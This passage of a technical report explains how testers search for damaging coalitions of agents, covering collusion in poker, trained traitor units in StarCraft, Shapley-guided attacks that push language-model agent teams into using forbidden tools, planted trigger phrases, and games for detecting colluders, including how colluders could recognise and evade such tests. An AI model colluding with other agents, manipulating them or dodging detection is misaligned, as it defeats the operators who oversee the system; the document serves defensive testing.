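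The size of the graph depends on how unevenly information is spread among the coalition's members. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this unevenness with a number called information complexity, *q*. If the game tree has H nodes and at most *b* actions at each decision, the graph has size at most H(b + 1)^(q+1), up to a constant factor. An earlier type of construction, which keeps every course of play separate, can reach b^(dq) in a game *d* moves deep. For a game with two actions at each of 12 moves and *q* = 3, the formulas give about 660,000 for the graph and 69 billion for the earlier construction.

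Carminati and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption about computation, no algorithm can remove the number of actions from the part of the running time that grows exponentially with *q*. This matters for language-model agents, whose actions include messages. With only 1,000 possible messages and *q* = 3, the factor (b + 1)^(q+1) is already about 10¹². The graph is practical for small formal models in which the colluders know nearly the same things. In experiments, Carminati and colleagues found the largest savings in games with low information complexity.

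### What collusion earns in small poker games

Poker is a convenient test because two players can secretly work against a third. Even if they cannot talk at the table, they can agree beforehand that certain bets signal something about their cards. Farina and colleagues computed strategies for such pairs in two simplified games, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card and there is one round of betting. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round.

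In fictitious team-play, an algorithm by Farina and colleagues, the team computes its best joint plan against the opponent's average play so far, then the opponent computes its best reply to the team's average play. As these steps repeat, the averages converge to optimal strategies. Finding the team's best joint plan against a fixed opponent is NP-hard, so Farina and colleagues gave the solver 15 seconds for each attempt and used the best plan it had found.

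The table shows the pair's average winnings in chips per hand. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average over the three seats.

| Game | Opponent acts first | Opponent acts second | Opponent acts third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 ranks | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 0.041 | 0.026 | −0.045 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn, 5 ranks | 0.043 | 0.016 | −0.028 | 0.010 |
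| Kuhn, 6 ranks | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.025 | 0.018 |
| Kuhn, 7 ranks | 0.059 | 0.029 | −0.026 | 0.021 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.148 | 0.197 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks | 0.199 | 0.142 | −0.022 | 0.106 |

Some seats are better than others, so a positive number in one column does not show that collusion helped. The average in the last column is more informative, because three players who rotated seats and all followed the same policy would each break even. It estimates how much the pair takes from an opponent who plays well and sits in each seat equally often, which is about a fifth of a chip per hand in three-rank Leduc poker.

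These estimates are rough. After 24 hours, the algorithm could not guarantee an error below 0.1 chips in the Leduc games. In the larger Kuhn games, Farina and colleagues report running times only for errors of at least 0.03 chips, which is more than the average gain.

Exact methods reach their limits quickly. The earlier algorithm by Celli and Gatti took 2 hours and 50 minutes on seven-rank Kuhn poker and ran out of memory on both Leduc games. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) describes a method about a thousand times faster than earlier ones, and reports that the team often needs only a few coordinated plans to reach its optimal payoff. This makes defence harder, because colluders could memorise such a scheme, but it also suggests that an attack search can succeed without exploring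 most of the possible plans.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

When a system is too large to solve, a tester can train an attacker by trial and error. The tester copies the system, freezes every agent outside the coalition and rewards the attacker whenever the team does badly. The attacker plays a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm makes the more damaging actions more likely, and this repeats until the attacker stops improving or the computing budget runs out. The tester then freezes the attacker and measures the damage in new episodes.

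Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach on a team of five units in the video game StarCraft II. They took over one unit and trained its policy to minimise

the expected value of Σ γᵗ Rₜ,

where Rₜ is the team's reward at time *t* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The four other units kept their original policies, so this was an ordinary learning problem for a single agent. They ran each attack for 500 games.

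| Behaviour of the captured unit | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Action it rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned attack | 9.39 | 0% |

The learned attack was the most damaging, but random actions had already made the team lose nearly every game. The win rate therefore shows that the team depends on all five units, but it reveals little about the quality of the attack. The unit's behaviour reveals more. It walked away and hid under the cruder attack, surviving its team's defeat, whereas under the learned attack it hid until its team was almost beaten and then usually went out to be killed as well.

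Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar traitor against teams built with two different learning methods. Win rates fell from at least 97% to between 0% and 6%, even when the traitor was one of eleven units. Each figure comes from only 32 games, and some of the drop may be because the team was left with ten fighters against eleven.

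Neither result shows whether the attacker can manipulate its teammates or merely stops helping them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, tried to train for manipulation directly. Their attacker gets its usual reward plus a bonus for pushing each victim towards a target action. A second agent chooses the targets by trial and error, looking for combinations that harm the whole group. To calculate the bonus, the method trains a network to predict the victims' next actions.

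The influence bonus needs careful design because mutual information, a standard statistical measure of influence, is high both when the attacker changes what the victims do and when it adapts its own actions to theirs. Li and colleagues removed the part that rewards adapting. When they put it back, the attack on one simulated robot did worse than a simple attack without the bonus.

Li and colleagues' method beat the competing attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In StarCraft, the attacker caused its teammates to arrive at different times and spread their fire over many enemies. Li and colleagues also tested the method on ten small physical robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under four other attacks, the remaining robots gathered as usual while the attacker drove away. Under their method, a victim left the group and joined the attacker.

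All three experiments trained a single attacker. For a coalition, a tester can train one network that sees all the members' observations and outputs all their actions, which corresponds to the controller described earlier. Alternatively, the tester can train a separate network for each member and reward them jointly. This keeps each member's information private but makes learning much harder.

Suppose four of the seven reviewers collude, the other three never make mistakes, and a fraudulent invoice needs four approvals to pass. The colluders start out rejecting every fraudulent invoice. If the tester trains them one at a time, none of them learns anything, because a single approval never changes the outcome. If all four train together and each independently tries approving in 1% of episodes, all four approve in only one episode in 100 million. A single controller that picks at random among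 the 16 combinations of their votes would find the attack after about 16 episodes.

### When training finds no attack

A tester who had trained the four colluders separately would have seen no fraud succeed, although the coalition can win every time. Training may also miss the most damaging attack because it stops before the attacker first succeeds, settles on a weak attack that no small change improves, or searches too narrow a class of policies. For example, an attacker without memory cannot learn to respond to a phrase that a partner used ten messages earlier.

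Limits on the attacker's power can have the same effect. In a second stage of their experiment, Lin and colleagues could only distort what the captured unit observed, in small steps, to trick it into harmful actions. With the smallest step size, the team won 83% of its games when the distortions aimed at the actions chosen by the learned attack, but only 2% when they aimed at the actions that the unit itself rated lowest. Testing only the first version would have made the team look fairly robust. With the largest step size, both versions reduced the win rate to zero. Similarly, anyone who had tried only the four older attacks on the robots tested by Li and colleagues would have thought them hard to influence.

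Repeating the training from different random starting points makes the tester less likely to miss an attack by chance. If each run has a 20% chance of finding an attack, five independent runs will all miss it 33% of the time, and twenty runs about 1% of the time. Because the question is about the worst case, the tester should report the strongest attacker rather than the average over runs, and measure its success again in new episodes so that a lucky score doesn't inflate the result. Restarts cannot help if the class of policies being searched contains no successful attack.

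A larger budget can address that problem if it includes more than computing time. The tester can give the attackers memory, a private channel or access to the full state, and see whether the damage increases. In a comparison of this kind by Lin and colleagues, controlling a unit directly lowered the team's reward by 10.65, and their best method of distorting its observations lowered it by 10.62, so limiting the attacker to observations barely reduced the damage. In a small version of the system, the tester can also compute the best joint attack exactly and check how close the learned attack comes to it.

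Testers can check the attack search by planting a weakness for it to find. The company could alter one honest reviewer so that it approves any invoice after two colleagues use a certain phrase, then run the attack search without telling its operators. If the search misses the phrase in most runs, its failure to find other attacks is little evidence that none exist. If it finds the phrase, the tester learns that it can find flaws of about that difficulty, so the planted flaws should range from obvious ones to some that require several colluders to act in the right order.

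## Searching for the most dangerous set of agents

The inner search described so far finds the best joint attack for a given coalition. To compute D(k), the tester also needs an outer search for the coalition whose best joint attack does the most damage.

The number of candidate coalitions grows quickly. Seven agents can form 63 coalitions of up to three members (7 of one, 21 of two and 35 of three). Twenty agents can form 21,699 coalitions of up to five members, and a hundred agents can form 75,287,520 of exactly five.

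Only coalitions of the largest allowed size need testing, because a new member can always keep its original policy, so adding one never reduces the most damage a coalition can do. This leaves 35 of the 63 coalitions to test in the first case and 15,504 of the 21,699 in the second. The shortcut fails for coalition exploitability, because a member that gains nothing lowers the average. It also assumes that the inner search finds the best attack, and a weak search can do worse with more members.

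If training an attacker for one coalition takes an hour and a half, testing 35 coalitions takes about two days on one machine, 15,504 take 2.7 years, and 75 million take nearly 13,000 years. Several machines can share the work, but this doesn't reduce the total computing time. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) studies how to divide such calculations among agents.

### Grouping agents by role

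Many large systems contain several agents that do the same job. If 100 agents are split evenly among four roles, and agents in the same role are interchangeable, the tester only has to know how many members a coalition has from each role. Five members can be spread over four roles in 56 ways, so the tester runs 56 attacks instead of 75 million, which takes three and a half days instead of 13,000 years.

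Voting theory also groups coalitions by how many members of each kind they contain. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) calls such a list of counts a coalition type. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, the type (5,4) stands for all 210 coalitions of the five permanent members and four of the ten others.

Two agents are interchangeable only if swapping them never changes what any coalition can do. Sharing a model and a prompt doesn't guarantee this. For example, a reviewer agent may be more useful to a coalition than the other reviewers if its comments always appear first or if it can send messages to the payroll agent.

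Roles are also hard to discover by experiment. *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011) gives an efficient algorithm for dividing agents into groups when their types are known, but proves that finding the types from coalition values alone can take exponentially many queries, even with only two types. For example, suppose any eleven of 20 agents can bring the system down, no nine can, and exactly one set of ten can. The agents in that set are one type and the rest are the other. A tester who can only try out coalitions may have to test most of the 184,756 sets of ten to find the one that can bring the system down.

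The roles should come from the system's design, including each agent's tools, permissions and channels. The tester can check them by swapping two agents with the same role and repeating the attack. If the damage differs, the grouping is wrong, but a few matching results don't prove that it is right.

### Greedy addition and a divided approval right

When agents are too varied to group, the tester can build a coalition one member at a time. Greedy addition starts with the single agent that can do the most damage, then repeatedly adds whichever agent increases the damage most until the coalition has *k* members. Choosing five members out of a hundred this way takes 490 attacks. Ranking by single-agent influence takes only 100, because the tester attacks through each agent alone and picks the *k* most damaging.

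Both methods can miss the worst coalition. Suppose the payment company has a shortcut for urgent payments. One agent, the opener, can open a release, and another, the confirmer, can confirm it. Neither can use the shortcut alone, but together they can pay out any sum without a vote. A third agent handles refunds and can misdirect small amounts by itself. The damage, in thousands of dollars, is as follows.

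| Coalition | Damage |
|---|---|
| Opener alone | 0 |
| Confirmer alone | 0 |
| Refund agent alone | 10 |
| Opener and confirmer | 100 |
| Refund agent and one of the others | 10 |
| All three | 110 |

With *k* = 2, greedy addition picks the refund agent first. Adding either the opener or the confirmer then does not increase the damage, so the search ends with a damage of 10 and misses that pair, which together can do 100. The single-agent ranking also puts the refund agent first, and it gives the opener and the confirmer the same score as every harmless agent in the company.

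Greedy addition works well if each agent adds less damage the larger the coalition already is. A classical theorem then guarantees that the coalition it finds does at least 63% of the greatest possible damage. But collusion is dangerous mainly when agents do more damage together than the total they would do separately, and the guarantee doesn't apply in that case.

Even without such a trap, the choice of a single agent may matter little. The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets one agent first, then the teammates that respond to help it. Choosing the first agent by its estimated effect on the team's value made the attack only slightly more severe than choosing it at random, and only in some scenarios.

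The tester could start with pairs instead of single agents, which takes 4,950 attacks for a hundred agents and finds any right split between two of them. The tester could also work backwards from a large coalition that can do 100 or more in damage, removing one agent at a time and putting an agent back if the damage falls below 100 without it. Starting from the three agents above, this leaves the opener and the confirmer. If the starting coalition also includes the seven reviewers, the search may end with four reviewers who can outvote the other three, so the tester should repeat it with different orders of removal.

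A tester can find some dangerous combinations of agents without running any attacks. *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* describes games by listing only the coalitions that achieve something their parts cannot, and this list is short if synergies are rare. When the danger comes from permissions divided among agents, the tester can compile the list from the company's access rules. A list compiled this way will not include agents that are dangerous together because one is good at persuading the other.

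### Selecting from hundreds of agents

Large groups of simulated robots or vehicles have no access rules to consult. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the most damaging set in systems of 50 to 400 agents, of which the attacker controlled between 4 and 200. They write the problem as two nested minimisations:

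min over sets K of *k* agents of [ min over attack policies α of J(α, β) ].

J is the system's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and β is the fixed policy of the agents outside K. The inner minimisation finds the best joint attack, and the outer one chooses the members of K. Li, Mao and colleagues prove that the outer problem is NP-hard. With a thousand agents, there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 of them.

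Training an attacker for every candidate set is out of the question, so their method predicts the result of an attack without carrying it out. It uses a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the crowd instead of to particular neighbours. From 100 recorded runs of normal operation, the method learns how much reward an agent would still earn under attack. At each step, it lowers the agent's ordinary value by

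(ε + ξ + εξ) × ‖Q‖.

Here ε is 1 if the attacker controls the agent completely and 0 if it doesn't, ξ is the share of all agents under the attacker's control, and ‖Q‖ measures the size of the agent's expected future rewards. Learning the predictor takes about an hour. In the battle simulation described below, a greedy version then selects the agents in less than a second. Another version uses reinforcement learning to choose them one at a time. Only the final set gets a fully trained attacker. Li, Mao and colleagues found that the predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with real attacks in one environment and 0.91 in another.

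The table shows results from a simulated battle in which the team has 144 agents. Lower rewards mean a more damaging attack, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Agents controlled | Random choice | Best of four other methods | Greedy version | Reinforcement learning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| 36 | 250 | 131 | 86 | 86 |
| 72 | −1,809 | −2,354 | −2,580 | −2,838 |

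One of the two versions did the most damage in 17 of the 18 tasks across three environments. Reinforcement learning beat greedy selection in 10 of them, mostly when the attacker controlled many agents. Choosing the agents with the most connections did little better than choosing at random. In the battle, those agents stand in the middle of the crowd, while the ones that matter are at the front. All members of the team follow the same learned policy, so grouping them by role would have hidden this difference.

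Searching can add considerable time. In a flocking simulation with 400 agents, half of them under the attacker's control, the reinforcement learning version took 9.8 hours, while random choice took 2.0. A tester could have attacked four random sets in those 9.8 hours and kept the most damaging one, which would be a fairer comparison than a single random choice.

A more basic limitation is that the formula predicts each agent's loss from its own situation and how many others the attacker controls, but ignores which others they are. For a set of fixed size, the predicted damage is therefore a sum of separate contributions, which leaves out any extra damage that particular agents could do together. Li, Mao and colleagues prove that separating the two searches preserves the worst set, but the proof relies on the same mean-field description. That description may be adequate for a crowd of similar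 robots, but it would miss the combination of the opener and the confirmer in the payment company.

### Shapley values and pairs that fit together

The Shapley value gives agents credit for what they add to coalitions, not only for what they can do alone. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Let v(C) be the damage that coalition C can do, and let *n* be the number of agents. The Shapley value of agent i is

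φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum is over every coalition C that doesn't contain i. If the agents join one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of C join before i. The second is the damage that i then adds.

The opener, the confirmer and the refund agent can join the coalition in six orders. The opener adds 100 in the three orders where the confirmer joins before it and nothing in the other three, so its value, the average over all six, is 50. By symmetry, the confirmer's value is also 50. The refund agent always adds 10, so its value is 10. Choosing the two agents with the highest values now finds the right pair.

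Shapley values can still mislead a tester, because they average over coalitions of every size. If the company divides the approval right among three agents instead of two, each has a value of about 33, well above the refund agent's 10. With *k* = 2, a tester who picks two of the three causes no damage.

Substitutes cause a different problem. Suppose there are two openers and two confirmers, and any opener can work with any confirmer. All four agents have a value of 25, but an opener and a confirmer can do 100 in damage while two openers can do none. To tell these pairs apart, the tester needs the Shapley interaction index, which is a weighted average of

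v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j}) + v(C)

over the coalitions C that contain neither i nor j, with weights |C|! (n − |C| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. It is positive if the two agents add more together than separately. For an opener and a confirmer it is about 33, and for two openers it is about −67.

Computing exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because the formula uses the damage of every possible coalition. Twenty agents have 1,048,576 coalitions, counting the empty one, which is about 68 times the 15,504 five-member coalitions that the tester wanted to avoid trying. *HiveMind* (2025), which uses Shapley values to improve the prompts of language-model agents, reduces the computation without approximation. It assigns zero to coalitions that cannot function in the workflow graph and reuses equivalent results. Assigning zero is risky in a search for collusion, because colluders may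 have a channel that the graph leaves out.

### Shapley-guided attacks on language-model agents

*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to teams of language-model agents in finance, software engineering and customer relations. Each team has an orchestrator at the top, group coordinators below it and specialists at the bottom. An attack succeeds if the team uses a restricted tool it should have refused to use. The attacker can manipulate up to *k* agents but not the one that holds the tool, so it has to influence that agent through messages.

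To measure the value of a coalition, Xu, Chen and colleagues replaced its members' outputs with false ones that were coordinated and looked harmless, then recorded how often the team took the forbidden action. They did this for 64 coalitions in each domain, mostly small ones. The finance team has six agents open to attack, so 64 coalitions cover every possibility and the values are exact for the sampled tasks. In the other two domains, the values are estimates.

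For a new task, the method averages the values from earlier tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar instructions. It then selects the coalition with the highest sum of Shapley values and pairwise interaction indices. In the example with two openers and two confirmers, a mixed pair scores 83 and a pair of openers scores −17. The score is only a guide to selection and doesn't predict damage, since the original opener and confirmer would score 200, twice the damage they can do.

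Another language model then writes manipulations for all members of the selected coalition at once and revises them after each failed attempt. Xu, Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against teams running on Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other two models. The table gives average success rates, in percent, when the attacker controls two agents.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
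|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS: hand-written additions to prompts | 0.0 | 2.3 | 15.3 |
| GCA: templates for collusion | 0.0 | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| AutoTransform: agent profiles rewritten by a model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.4 |
| AiTM: attacks revised after reflection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MASTRIKE | 61.8 | 55.6 | 51.0 |

The methods in the table differ both in how they choose agents and in how they write and revise the attack, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from Shapley values. To find out, a tester would have to keep the attack procedure fixed and change only how the agents are chosen.

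Xu, Chen and colleagues also designed the tasks so that an attack would need several agents, so the success rates are not estimates for ordinary workloads. Attack success rates were lowest in customer relations, at 35% or less in every category. These low rates are weak evidence of safety, because the same teams completed almost none of the legitimate tasks involving deals.

A few agents accounted for most of the attacks' success, but these agents differed from task to task. Two agents with high individual values did not always make a strong pair. In a task about leaking personal data, the data engineer and the site reliability engineer both had high values, but their interaction was weak. The older methods sometimes did worse when they controlled more agents, because the manipulated agents contradicted one another. Adding agents to a coalition can't reduce the damage its best attack could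 do, so a success rate that falls as agents are added is a sign that the search is missing stronger attacks.

Enumeration is still better for small teams. Six agents form only 15 pairs, so a tester studying two colluders on one task could attack every pair instead of first estimating 64 coalition values. The estimates are worthwhile when they carry over to many tasks, or when replacing outputs takes much less work than developing a full attack.

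### When a coalition exists but its members are unknown

Sometimes testers need to find out which agents are already colluding. For example, a marketplace operator may suspect that some bidders share their profits but not know which ones. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) proposes identifying colluding agents by giving them specially designed games to play.

Their test for two agents is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The operator proposes that both defect. Independent agents will defect, but two agents that share their rewards can raise their total from 2 to 6 by cooperating, so the operator can detect the coalition when they refuse to defect.

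Testing every pair among a hundred agents takes 4,950 games. Xu, Ling and Fang combine many of these games into one by adding up their payoffs. If any agent departs from the proposal, at least one pair is colluding, and the operator finds it by repeatedly halving the set of suspects. This takes at most n log₂ n + 3n games, or 964 for a hundred agents. A hundred agents can be divided into coalitions in about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways, so any method that gets one yes-or-no answer per game needs at least 385 games to distinguish them all.

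An operator who can see which agents depart from the proposal learns much more from each game. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) uses a one-sided game in which agent j can give up 1 point so that agent i receives 2. Agent j will refuse if it is independent, but will accept if it shares its rewards with i, because their total rises by 1.

Suppose that agents 1 and 4 are one coalition and agents 2 and 3 are another. In the first round, every agent can do this favour for any agent with a lower number. Agent 2 refuses, so it isn't colluding with agent 1. Agents 3 and 4 each do a favour, so each has a partner with a lower number. In the second round, both can do a favour only for agent 1. Agent 4 does so and agent 3 refuses, so two rounds are enough to show that agent 4 is colluding with agent 1 and agent 3 with agent 2.

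All the searches run at the same time, so the method needs at most log₂ n + 2 rounds. Real operators may not be free to design any game they like, so Xu, Feng and Fang also give bounds for more restricted settings. The last column below is calculated from their formulas.

| What the operator can design | Maximum number of rounds | With 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any game | log₂ n + 2 | 8 |
| Congestion games, in which agents choose routes | log₂ n + 2 | 8 |
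| Games in which each agent interacts with at most *d* others | 2n/d + 2 log₂ d + 1 | 55 if *d* = 4 |
| Second-price auctions with a minimum price for each bidder | (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1, where *c* is the size of the largest coalition | 46 if *c* = 5 |

In the auctions, some bidders want the item but would have to pay a minimum price that leaves them no profit. Others could buy it for nothing but have no use for it, so they have a reason to bid only if they can pass the item to a partner.

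These bounds assume that every agent is rational, that colluders share their rewards completely, and that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition, which doesn't change during the test. The operator must also observe each agent's choices without error. If 1% of observations are wrong, independently of one another, an agent whose placement depends on eight observations has an 8% chance of being assigned to the wrong coalition. Repeating every round three times and taking the majority result reduces this to about 0.2% but requires 24 rounds.

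The assumption about rewards is the most doubtful one for language models. An agent trained to be helpful may give up a point for an agent it has never encountered, and the method would then wrongly assign it to a coalition. An operator could measure this tendency beforehand by running the same games with agents that have had no contact.

Xu, Feng and Fang leave open the cases in which observations are noisy, coalitions change, or agents know about the test and respond strategically. The last case matters most for security, because colluders that recognise the game can refuse every favour, losing a few points, and the operator will conclude that each of them is acting alone. Even a correct answer identifies only the coalition that exists during the test. The operator can use it to decide which agents to remove, but D(k) also depends on coalitions that have not yet formed.

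## How the cost of exhaustive checking grows

To rule out successful collusion by coalitions that have not yet formed, a tester has to check every coalition that could form or find a general argument that none can succeed. The amount of work depends on whether the task is checking or design. In a checking task, the agents' policies are fixed, and the tester asks whether any allowed coalition has a successful joint deviation. For example, a company might want to know whether any three of its seven reviewers can get a fraudulent invoice paid. In a design task, the tester looks for the policies that resist coalitions best, such as the reviewer behavior that leaves colluders the least to gain. Design is usually harder because there are many candidate policies and each one needs checking.

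Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. A problem is NP-complete if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and if a fast algorithm for the problem would yield one for every other problem with that property. A problem is coNP-complete if the same holds with "no" answers in place of "yes" answers. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any problem of either kind, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

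### Choosing the members when the attack is obvious

Checking can be hard even if each coalition's best joint attack is easy to find. For example, the payment company could split each of many approval rights between two agents, as it did with the opener and the confirmer, so that each pair can steal one dollar if both agents belong to the coalition. The best joint attack is to use every pair inside the coalition, and the damage in dollars equals the number of those pairs. The tester only has to choose the *k* members.

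Draw a graph with a node for each agent and an edge between the two agents of each pair. A coalition of *k* agents contains at most k(k − 1)/2 edges, and it contains that many only if all its members are connected to one another. Such a set is a clique. Therefore

D(k) = k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains a clique of *k* nodes.

Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, and every graph corresponds to some way of splitting approval rights. A polynomial-time algorithm for D(k) could therefore be used to solve the clique problem, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. For example, with five agents and the pairs AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, D(3) is 3 because A, B and C form a clique. Without the pair BC, there would be no clique of three and D(3) would be 2.

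The reduction also shows why an attack is easier to prove than safety. If ten of a hundred agents can steal 45 dollars, a tester can prove it by naming them, and anyone can check by counting the pairs. If no ten agents can steal that much, the tester has no known method of proving it that is comparably short for every graph. Deciding whether some coalition can do a given amount of damage is NP-complete in this example, and deciding whether no coalition can is coNP-complete. A proof of safety may therefore have to be extremely long for some systems.

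The hardness depends on the maximum coalition size, *k*, growing with the number of agents. If *k* stays at five, the number of possible coalitions grows polynomially, and doubling the number of agents from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of five-member coalitions by about 34. If up to a third of the agents may collude, doubling the number of agents from 30 to 60 multiplies the number of coalitions of the largest size by about 140 million.

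### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Two results on the complexity of verifying strong Nash equilibria, in which no coalition has a joint deviation that benefits all its members, appear to contradict each other. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017), in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, prove that verifying one is in P. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, prove that verifying one is coNP-complete, even if each agent has only a few actions and its payoff depends on at most three other agents.

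Both theorems are correct, but they measure running time against different inputs. A full payoff table lists every agent's payoff for every joint action. With *n* agents and *m* actions each, that is n × mⁿ numbers. If each payoff depends only on the agent's own action and those of three neighbours, a compact description needs at most n × m⁴ numbers. The table below assumes three actions per agent.

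| Agents | Numbers in the full payoff table | Numbers in the compact description | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15,309 | 567 | 127 |
| 20 | 70 billion | 1,620 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁹ | 8,100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The size of the full table already grows exponentially with the number of agents. An algorithm that tries every coalition can therefore run in time polynomial in the size of the table and still be far too slow for anyone who starts from the 8,100 numbers. Gottlob and colleagues show, for example, that if the input is the full table, a computer can find in polynomial time all the strong equilibria in which agents don't randomise.

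Gatti and colleagues also hold the number of agents, n, constant, so their algorithm can go through all 2ⁿ coalitions in polynomial time. But their bound for checking the largest coalition includes the factor m^(n² + n), where m is the number of actions per agent. With ten actions per agent, this factor is 10¹² for three agents and 10⁵⁶ for seven, so a polynomial-time check can still be too slow to run.

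Their bound is so high partly because they let agents randomise, which makes deviations harder to check than one might expect. The following game has the same structure as one of their examples. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A plays 2 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A plays 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both play 3, neither can gain alone, and no other cell gives both more than 1. But if each tosses a coin between actions 1 and 2, each gets 2.5 on average. A tester who tried only non-random joint actions would therefore wrongly conclude that both playing 3 is a strong Nash equilibrium.

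This difficulty arises because a deviation counts only if every member gains. It does not arise for the damage D(k), for coalition exploitability (the largest average gain of any allowed coalition) or for the stricter form of k-resilience, which fails if even one member gains. Under those criteria, randomising never helps a coalition that faces fixed policies. In the example, the pair can raise its average payoff from 1 to 2.5 without randomising, by moving to the top left cell.

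### How local dependence can hide a large coalition

Checking is hard even when each agent depends on only three others. Gottlob and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "x and y, or z and not x". Deciding whether every choice of truth values satisfies at least one condition is coNP-complete.

One group of agents chooses the truth values. Each condition has its own agent, and these condition agents sit at the bottom of a tree of relay agents with a challenger at the top. In the starting arrangement, everyone earns 1. The condition agents, the relays and the challenger can each earn 2 by switching to a special action, but a relay earns 2 only if all its neighbours also switch, and a condition agent only if its condition is false. They therefore earn 2 only if they all switch together and the agents choosing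 truth values make every condition false. A successful coalition exists exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula false.

Each agent in this game looks at at most three neighbours, but the only successful coalitions include every relay and every condition agent. A tester who examined one neighbourhood at a time would not find any of these coalitions.

Limiting coalition size removes this source of hardness. If at most five of 100 agents can collude and each has three actions, there are about 18 billion ways to choose a five-member coalition and a joint action. A computer that evaluates a million of them per second finishes in about five hours. Training an attacker for each of these coalitions would take nearly 13,000 years. The exhaustive check is faster mainly because it uses a model in which the effect of a deviation is quick to calculate.

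### Finding an arrangement that withstands every coalition

Gottlob and colleagues show that, for compactly described games in which agents choose definite actions, deciding whether a strong Nash equilibrium exists is harder still. The problem is complete for the class Σ₂, whose questions have the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some condition holds?" Here the choice is an action for each agent, and the reply is a coalition with a joint deviation. As far as anyone knows, even a computer that could answer any NP question instantly could not solve all such problems in polynomial time.

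Limiting coalition size helps less with designing a system than with checking one. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Mona Rahn and Guido Schäfer about graph coordination games, in which agents earn more by making the same choice as their neighbours. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists in these games is NP-complete even if coalitions have constant size, but if the graph is a tree, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

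When agents may randomise, the problem is hard even with two or three of them. According to Liu and colleagues, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2008 that deciding existence is NP-complete for symmetric games with two players. In 2022, Marie Louisa Tølbøll Berthelsen and Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen proved that with three players the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP and is probably larger.

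The three-player result conflicts with a claim by Gatti and colleagues that finding a strong equilibrium is in NP for any constant number of agents. They reason that one can guess an equilibrium and verify it in polynomial time. But their verification theorem covers only probabilities that are fractions of whole numbers, and equilibria with three players may require irrational probabilities, which can't be written out in full. This limit probably explains the conflict, and the later three-player result is more reliable.

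### Why typical payoff tables are easier

Worst-case results describe the hardest games of a given size, which may be rare. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013), in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*, found that small random changes to the payoffs make a strong equilibrium easy to find. All the difficulty comes from equilibria in which agents randomise, and almost any change to the payoffs destroys those.

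Each outcome of a two-player game can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two players' payoffs. If each player has two actions, a randomised strong equilibrium requires the four points to form a parallelogram with the equilibrium inside it. The players can reach any point on the edges if one of them picks a definite action and the other randomises. Unless the parallelogram is flat, with all four points on one line, some point on an edge gives both players more than the equilibrium does, so they would gain by deviating together.

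The coin-tossing arrangement in the table above is such a case. The two payoffs in each of the four cells it uses add up to 5, so the players cannot both do better than 2.5. Adding 0.1 to both payoffs in the top left cell leaves the game without any strong equilibrium. The corresponding equilibrium then pays each player about 2.525, but each gets 2.55 if A always plays 1 and B tosses a fair coin.

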